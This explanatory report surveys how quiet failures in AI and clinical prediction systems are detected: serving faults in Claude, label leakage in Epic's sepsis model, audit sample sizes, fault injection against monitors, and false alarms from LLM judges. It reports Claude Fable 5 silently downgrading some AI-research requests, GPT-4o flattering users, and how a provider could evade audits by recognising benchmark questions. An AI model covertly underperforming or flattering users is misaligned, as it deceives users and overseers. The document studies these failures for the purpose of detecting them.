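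Anthropic credits users with making it possible to find and fix these problems. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with over 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). But even detailed logs can be misleading. In reply to one user's analysis, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, explained that a setting the user had noticed hid the model's reasoning from the display without reducing it.

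None of these investigations began with an alarm from a continuous quality test. This is weaker evidence against such tests than it may seem, because faults they catch within an hour rarely lead to public postmortems.

### The suspicion of deliberate degradation

Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though many users suspect that companies secretly serve worse models to save money. The details of the three faults fit Anthropic's statement. Inserting Thai words into English answers wouldn't save money, and the misrouting followed changes made on particular dates. But the postmortem is the company's own account, and outsiders can't inspect its servers.

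*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that high costs give providers a reason to substitute smaller or quantized models, which store their weights less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could avoid detection by recognizing benchmark questions or mixing answers from the real and substitute models. Mixing dilutes the substitute's effect on test results, which is also how the accidental faults stayed hidden. Standard tests may also be poor at detecting compression. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) found that quantized models kept passing refusal and multiple-choice tests but volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers, though he is less certain that more compression makes this worse.

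Anthropic did deliberately limit one of its models, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The system card disclosed that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.05% of requests (Noqta, 2026). Even if every affected answer had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

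Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after protests, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. The safeguard was meant to restrict certain uses, not to save computing power, so the case doesn't contradict the 2025 denial. But it does show that a provider can lower the quality of selected answers without telling the people who receive them.

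Users made new accusations of sabotage later in the year. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company degraded answers about AI research while serving them, apart from an error in Fable 5's first two days. The system card had announced that degradation as a policy, so calling it an error is generous. Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited some research abilities in the later Fable 5.2 model itself. Some users had treated Claude's admissions as proof, but the entrepreneur Drew Breunig objected that the model nearly always apologizes after a failed session, even when it made the right decision.

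Log probabilities are better evidence. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that outsiders can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning by repeatedly comparing the token probabilities a service returns. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method would have missed the Fable 5 safeguard unless the test prompts had included requests about AI development, because other requests still went to the usual model.

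## A hospital sepsis model whose test score overstated its usefulness

The Epic Sepsis Model ran as intended and scored well in its developer's own tests, but it gave doctors little information beyond what they already suspected. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to find patients before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

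### What the model predicts and how researchers score it

The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a higher risk of sepsis. The inputs come from the patient's electronic record and include whether doctors have prescribed antibiotics. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold, which Epic recommends setting between 5 and 8.

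Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of septic patients the model flags against the share of other patients it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score, $S_+$, than a random patient without it, $S_-$, with ties counting half:

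$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S_+ > S_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_+ = S_-)$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The formula does not account for when the model gave a patient a high score or whether a doctor had already started treatment by then.

### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model issued alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

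The most useful alerts would have been for septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 183 such patients among those the model flagged, or about one in 38.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the scores. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition of sepsis was the wrong one for patients and hospitals, though he did not think Epic had miscalculated.

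Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it couldn't have raised the AUROC, which is calculated across every threshold.

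### Doctors' orders as leaked labels

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model could identify patients before doctors acted. The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. It treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test (lactate often rises in severe sepsis). In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

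| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so flagging a randomly chosen fifth of the hospital's patients would have worked about as well.

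Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. A label is the answer that a prediction is scored against, in this case whether the patient had sepsis. It leaks when the inputs contain information that exists only because someone already suspects the answer. In SWE-bench Verified the answers had leaked into the training data, but here the model gets them from the patient's record each time it makes a prediction.

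Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A "model" gives a score of 1 once a patient's record contains a culture order and 0 otherwise. A septic patient outscores a non-septic one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and they tie with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.72 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.26 = 0.85$$

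This is a better score than Epic reported for its own model, but every alert comes after the doctor has already acted on the same suspicion. Counting only predictions made before patients meet the sepsis criteria doesn't fix the problem. If each order comes 46 minutes before that point, the median for blood cultures in the Michigan data, the AUROC is still 0.85 and the model appears to give 46 minutes of warning. The problem goes away when only predictions made before the order count, because every patient then has a score of 0, all pairs tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

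Leakage probably explains only part of the decline at Michigan, because the Epic model also had less data early in a stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before any order, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. By this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have occurred without leakage.

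The scoring method may also have lowered the model's AUROC. It used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, so the patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score. This could explain how the AUROC fell below 0.5.

In Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental, since hospital records already contained the time of every order.

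### How alerts change the labels

Monitoring the model in daily use can't establish whether it works, because its alerts affect the records that staff use to judge it. Many hospitals and researchers now define sepsis by the Sepsis-3 standard, which requires a suspected infection together with organ dysfunction. Software that applies this definition to records marks an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody treats therefore never counts as a case. If the model flags that patient and the doctors ignore the alert, the alert counts as a false alarm.

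Alerts that doctors do act on can distort the count in either direction. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody saw the alerts.

| Effect of the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Apparent share of correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% |
| Early treatment prevents organ damage in 10 patients | 10 | 10% |
| Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 15 patients whose organ damage has another cause | 35 | 35% |

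The alerts look worst in the second row, where they help, and best in the third, where they lead to unnecessary treatment.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this effect may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's revised model. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when hospitals introduced the model. The hospitals had also already used the first version's alerts, so the change for doctors was small. But a steady rate is only weak reassurance, because prevented cases and wrongly labeled ones can cancel out.

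The altered labels can also carry over into the next model. Each hospital in that study had adjusted the revised model using its own past records. If those records were made while the first version was issuing alerts, the revised model learned partly from diagnoses that the first version had prompted.

### Silent trials and randomized rollouts

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients but nobody treating them sees the results, so its alerts can't change the labels. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on 198,494 patient encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals before deciding whether to use the revised model. A silent trial still needs the time restriction that Kamran and colleagues used, because doctors continue to order tests and the model uses those orders as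 inputs, which causes label leakage. A silent trial is also difficult once a hospital depends on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed them for patient care.

Neither method shows whether alerts help patients. In response to the 2024 study, Epic said hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta and colleagues trace a 44% reduction to a study that compared one hospital population before and after the alerts began. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that greater awareness may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases.

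Diagnosing more mild cases could by itself produce a reduction of that size. If a hospital diagnoses 100 cases and 20 patients die, the odds of death are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If it also diagnoses 60 mild cases who would all have survived anyway, the odds are 20 to 140, or 0.14. The odds fall by 43% even though no lives were saved. The evidence on antibiotics is also mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon septic patients received them.

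A randomized rollout avoids these problems. The hospital decides by chance which wards receive alerts first and compares deaths among all patients, including those with no sepsis diagnosis. Randomizing wards is better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may become more watchful with the rest.

An effect on deaths is hard to detect because a trial would need so many patients. In the data of Wong, Currey and colleagues, 1,631 of 227,091 encounters ended in a hospital death, and 755 of those patients had sepsis. A trial that counted all hospital deaths would need roughly a million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in sepsis deaths. Time to antibiotics is much easier to study, and a randomized trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, published in 2022, measured that instead.

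### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that it also uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model. The new version's inputs still include medication and procedures, so leakage remains possible.

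The first outside results were good. In a 2025 study of emergency patients, which Dutta and colleagues cite, the new version had an AUROC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. Three more evaluations followed in 2026. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, a silent trial at three Boston-area hospitals. The table compares the results for Sepsis-3. One column uses a single score for each patient, and the other judges each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 8 or 12 hours.

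| Evaluation | Alerts visible to staff | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | No | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored the revised model on predictions made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, much higher than the first version's at Michigan. But the alerts were live, and when a doctor orders a culture because of an alert, that alert looks like an early warning.

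Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the predictions, and they reported no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognized sepsis. Their test was not very demanding, because they dated Sepsis-3 from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so leaving out predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop may partly reflect a different mix of patients, because another measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, also rose.

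The mix of patients also affects the headline AUROC. About two-thirds of the patients at Mass General Brigham went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to rank below a septic patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues explain why measuring a model's performance per patient can overstate it. They took the model's highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and its highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This left out any false alarm that a septic patient had set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set one off, since half of them left within 4.7 hours. The model gave about 24 false alerts for each true one when counted by individual prediction, compared with 6 when counted by patient. When the researchers simulated silencing a patient's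 alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

Their AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than the other per-prediction results. They used Epic's general version without local training, and they calculated the AUROC for each hour of the stay, then averaged the results. Pooling all the hours instead can raise the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs.

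Even a correct alert may come too late. The median warning before Sepsis-3 onset was about 2 hours at Tuttle's hospitals and 3.4 hours at Dutta's. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than doctors on a busy ward, but the result suggests that Sepsis-3 onset is a late target for an early-warning model.

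Epic's separate sepsis model for children scores well on a different misleading measure. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that the model found only 36% of 189 sepsis cases in 166,943 emergency visits, yet 99% of the children it did not flag were free of sepsis. A model that never issued an alert would reach 99.9% on that measure.

A review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic objected that most of the studies evaluated its first-generation models and pointed to the 2026 validation at four health systems. The objection is fair for the revised model, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

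## Which checks expose which failures, and what they cost

Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for three years before an outside study cast doubt on it. OpenAI took four days to begin withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, but a doctor could not tell from a single alert that the sepsis score reflected suspicions doctors already had. The table compares nine cases, and its last column gives the check that would probably have revealed each fault with the least effort.

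| Case | What failed | What looked normal | What exposed it | Time taken | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | Copies of the same weights drifted apart | Loss, accuracy | Work on another error | 10 days | Compare hashes of the copies |
| TRL's GRPO trainer | One ratio per answer instead of one per token | Loss, reward | A contributor reading DeepSeek's formula | Not known | Exact KL calculation on two-token answers |
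| Two engines, one model | The engines disagreed about token probabilities | KL estimates (reward did fall) | A run with matched engines | Hundreds of steps | Compare both probabilities in the first batch |
| GPT-4o update | Training favored flattery | Offline evaluations, A/B test | Users | About 3 days | Repeat a question with the user's opinion reversed |
| Legal model | The reward ignored missing answers | Reward, answer length | An accuracy test | One training run | Count responses with an answer line |
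| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests, memorized answers | Benchmark scores | OpenAI's audit | 2024 to February 2026 | Review the tasks that strong models fail |
| Random rewards | The gain did not come from the reward's content | Rising MATH-500 score | Control runs and new problems | Not known | One run with random rewards |
| Claude, 2025 | Three serving faults | Evaluations, staged releases | User complaints | 30 days to the first fix | Alert when a short request reaches a long-context server |
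| Epic Sepsis Model | Inputs included doctors' orders | The developer's AUROC | Outside validation | 3 years | Score only predictions made before any order |

In four of these cases, engineers could have written down the broken rule in advance. The rules were that copies of a weight must be equal, a KL estimate must match its definition, identical weights should give identical probabilities, and short requests should go to ordinary servers. Testing such a rule takes little computing time and rarely requires judgment. Thinking of the rule is the hard part, which is why TrainCheck derives rules from sample runs.

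Detecting the failures of GPT-4o, the legal model, SWE-bench Verified and the sepsis model required an independent measure of quality, because the software could do exactly what its developers had specified and still fail. Human judgments, tracked alongside a proxy reward, are one such measure. The random rewards raised a question about cause, and answering it required a control run, however accurate the test score. Hospitals also need a comparison group to find out whether sepsis alerts save lives.

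### How many answers an audit needs

In an independent audit, someone draws answers at random and judges them by a standard that played no part in training. If the system fails at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. An auditor who finds no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

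If an audit finds no failures in 300 answers, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. Bajaj proposes a maximum of one medium-severity failure per 1,000 requests, or 0.1%, for uses such as medical triage and credit decisions. An audit would need about 3,000 answers with no failures to show that a system met that standard. Her "failure budget" counts only the failures that operators observe, so silent failures use none of it. Her worked example also contains a tenfold error, because five weighted failures in 100,000 requests would use 5% of such a budget, not the 50% given in her table.

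The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, 300 clean answers rule out failure rates above about 2%, not 1%. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a failure detector for systems that extract data from technical documents, found no false alarms in 207 cases. If the cases were independent, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be 1.4%. But many of them were related, and the paper gives upper limits of 4.0% or about 11%, depending on how it groups them.

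Detecting a decline takes many more answers than ruling out a high failure rate. Suppose an auditor judges $n$ answers before a change and $n$ different ones after it, with true success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that, the true difference must exceed this threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting $p_1-p_2 = 2.80\,\mathrm{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

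$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Success before | Success after | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 1,770 |
| 80% | 79.6% | 158,000 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 |

The second and third rows can describe the same serving fault, which affects 1% of requests. The second row covers the average over all requests, and the third covers only the affected ones. An auditor who knows which requests to separate needs only about 20 affected ones, and a random sample of roughly 2,000 requests would contain about 20. If the fault affects half as many requests, the overall average falls half as much, and detecting the fall takes four times as many answers.

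At five minutes per answer, people would need 295 hours to judge both groups in the first row and more than 26,000 hours to judge both in the second. People can't grade enough answers to detect a small fault from an average, so companies that monitor averages depend on automatic graders.

Comparing two versions of a system on the same questions makes an audit cheaper. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the old version gets right and $c$ the share that only the new version gets right. The formula becomes

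$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

With $b = 5\%$ and $c = 2\%$, the success rate again falls by three percentage points, but about 600 questions are enough to detect the drop. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison.

None of these formulas accounts for variation between runs of the same system. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, enough to hide a real three-point decline or create a false one. In her comparison of two configurations, a lead of 0.054 shrank to 0.0035 when she ran each configuration three times. A single task had contributed an apparent advantage of 0.300, which disappeared in the repeated runs.

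### Planting faults to test the alarms

When a monitor has never raised an alarm, its operators can't tell whether the system is healthy or the monitor is useless. To find out, an engineer can use fault injection, which means copying a healthy run, planting one known error in the copy, and checking which monitors raise an alarm. Running the monitors on the original shows how often they raise false alarms.

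*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that collected a language model's grades and silently recorded a score of 3 whenever it could not read the reply. An automatic search for better grading prompts produced one with the scoring rubric deleted, which made the grader's replies unreadable and turned every score into a 3. The average error against human scores still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the original grader gave too many 4s and 5s. The search therefore selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake. Injecting one deliberately unreadable reply would have exposed the default score.

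The share of planted faults that a monitor flags is misleading by itself, because a monitor that flags everything finds every fault. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty}) - \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{correct})$$

The runs came from AI agents working with medical records. Ghafouri planted one error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test, in each of 416 copies of these runs and asked six language models to judge them. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and $\Delta$ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged. This result follows from the definition, because even a capable judge can't separate faulty and correct runs that look identical to it.

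When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the replies from the records system, $\Delta$ rose to 0.81 for these errors, with false alarms on 7% of correct runs. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full medical record detected 97% of the planted errors. That figure is high partly because the checker's rules cover many of the error types that Ghafouri planted.

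*ARGUS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring particle detectors, found that fixed rules there also caught the faults they were written for but almost nothing else, and raised hardly any false alarms. A monitor trained on healthy data also found faults that no rule covered. The detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* found all 50 silent failures planted in runs of one model, while a score based only on the output found none. But the planted failures removed exactly the tools whose use the detector's rules checked, so the paper does not claim that the detector would find silent failures in general.

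Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on model training, reported in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*. They planted 16 types of fault in reinforcement learning on an arithmetic-style task, producing 768 faulty runs to compare with 11 healthy ones. Their detector looks for departures from healthy runs in signals such as reward, KL divergence, entropy and answer length. It found 79% of the obvious faults and 59% of the subtle ones. Without the healthy runs as a reference, it found only 12% of the obvious faults.

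Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 99.6% in both settings. With so few normal runs, a detector that flagged every run would have reached 96.7% on the obvious faults. The published figures imply one false alarm among the 11 normal runs, a rate of 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 41%.

The experiment also provides little evidence about silent faults. After each run, Zhang and colleagues checked that the planted fault had produced the expected change in the recorded signals, and kept only the runs that passed. This would have excluded any fault that left every signal normal. A fairer test would confirm from the code that the fault was active and keep the run regardless of the signals.

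Planting faults in a full-sized training run is expensive. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) instead uses a smaller copy of a mixture-of-experts model. In both the original model and the copy, a planted precision fault shifted the gap between generation and training probabilities and raised the KL divergence. This suggests that a small copy can reproduce some software faults, though it may not reproduce faults that arise only at full scale.

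Injection experiments can't show how common a fault is. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* deliberately used higher error rates than those reported for large training systems, and describes its experiments as stress tests. It also injected the errors into the processor's instructions, because errors inserted by ordinary software don't spread realistically through a calculation.

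### More monitors, more false alarms

If each of $k$ independent monitors wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of sound answers, the chance that a sound answer triggers at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

If 21 independent monitors each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad answers but flags 1% of sound ones, about 92% of its alarms are false.

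MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem with language-model judges that each look for one kind of failure. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags. Once, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to establish that only the measurement had changed.

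The team then recalibrated 21 judges. It chose a model for each one, rewrote many of the instructions so that doubtful cases passed, and ran most judges several times, raising an alarm only if every run failed the answer. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of sound answers, three independent runs would all fail the same sound answer only 0.1% of the time. But if each run catches 90% of real failures, all three would catch the same failure only 73% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to share mistakes, so in practice the drops in false alarms and in detected failures are both smaller.

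On a synthetic set of 2,482 cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that the team confirmed as real rose from 24 to 43. To check that the judges still worked, the team used a form of fault injection. It gave them 570 artificial answers with severe failures, and they caught every one. But one judge had only 12 such cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%.

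The new settings are suited to detecting severe, isolated failures. The revised sycophancy judge fails an answer only if unearned praise dominates it, so a model that became slightly more flattering in every answer could pass each time. To detect such a gradual shift in tone, the team would need to track average flattery over many answers, at the sample sizes calculated above.

Planting faults doesn't remove the need to review false alarms. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which plants defects in software design diagrams, found that its method produced a useful ranking of automatic judges, but people still had to assess false positives and ambiguous verdicts.

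### The claim that 53% of incidents are silent

Fault injection measures how well a monitor works, but not how many real failures escape notice. Bajaj classes 19 of 36 public AI incidents (53%) as silent. She collected the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports. The 53% excludes 14 composite incidents she wrote based on anonymized company experience.

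Bajaj labeled every incident herself. An incident counts as immediate if an alert fired within minutes, delayed if people discovered it within hours or days, and silent if only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed it weeks or months later. The boundary between delayed and silent is hard to apply. She labeled a change in GPT-4's behavior silent, although developers noticed it after about a week. She labeled the invented citations in the court case *Mata v. Avianca* delayed, even though they are one of her opening examples of evaluation blindness.

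Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation itself, which are silent by definition in her taxonomy. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent.

A second person, Meta engineer Mukund Pandey, assigned each of 20 incidents to one of six failure classes and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. Pandey also wrote the diversity simulation that Bajaj cites as evidence, a connection she discloses. A bigger limitation is that he did not judge whether the incidents were silent, so the 53% rests on Bajaj's labels alone.

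The collection also includes Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office used from 1999 and whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post office branches. Horizon shows an organization trusting a faulty record, but it was conventional software, not machine learning, so it can't help measure how often AI systems fail silently. Leaving it out would change the result only slightly, to 51% or 54% depending on how Bajaj labeled it.

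How incidents become public is a much larger problem. Suppose an industry has 1,000 failures, of which 900 trigger an alert and 100 are silent. Engineers fix most of the failures with alerts quickly, so only 1% of those become public, while 10% of the silent ones do enough damage to reach a court or a newspaper. The public record then contains 9 failures with alerts and 10 silent ones, so the silent share appears to be 53% when it is actually 10%.

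The bias could also run the other way, because a failure that nobody discovers can't appear in any collection. Bajaj acknowledges that severe incidents are overrepresented and believes that evaluation failures are undercounted. But she calls the 53% figure robust because including her own composites gives 52%, and incidents that she wrote and labeled herself can't confirm it. The data show that serious failures have escaped monitoring in several kinds of system, but they don't give a usable estimate of how often this happens.

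### What to build first

Bajaj proposes adding measurements until every failure class has one, and many engineers already work this way. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that all the teams it studied recorded signals at every stage, from incoming data to predictions. Gaps remained where data passes from one system to another, which suggests that covering each stage is not enough. More signals also don't help much if they share the same error, as the thumbs-up reward and the A/B test did for GPT-4o.

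Others favor fewer signals that are easier to interpret. Rohlfs and colleagues treat the attention of the people who read the alarms as the scarce resource. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that capability, robust behavior and disclosure should be kept as separate kinds of evidence, because a combined safety score hides conflicts between them. However, a small set of signals can't reveal faults it doesn't cover. For example, the release tests for the GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy because none of them tested for it.

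Checking the code can catch a wrong computation before it affects a model. In the strictest form, engineers prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. Attempting such a proof could have exposed TRL's wrong ratio, but a successful proof would not show whether a correctly implemented reward is harmful.

Testing is more common than proof but less reliable. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* used patterns from old bug reports to find 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had existed for over three years. A standard differential test, which compares results from CPUs and GPUs, could not have detected 96% of them. The paper explains that most types of silent bug have no general test of correctness, so someone must work out the right result for each case.

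The cases support starting with checks of rules that have exact answers, because these checks take few resources and raise few false alarms. The resources saved can then go toward independent judgments of quality, which code checks can't replace. A team that uses a trusted library without changing it may have reason to turn to quality checks sooner.

In statements from 2026, frontier developers describe checks they added after problems appeared, such as Anthropic's broader evaluations of Claude Code and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks. These statements cover a product and public benchmarks, so they don't show how well either company checks its training code. A developer could provide much stronger evidence by publishing the share of planted training faults its monitors detect and how often they raise false alarms on healthy runs.
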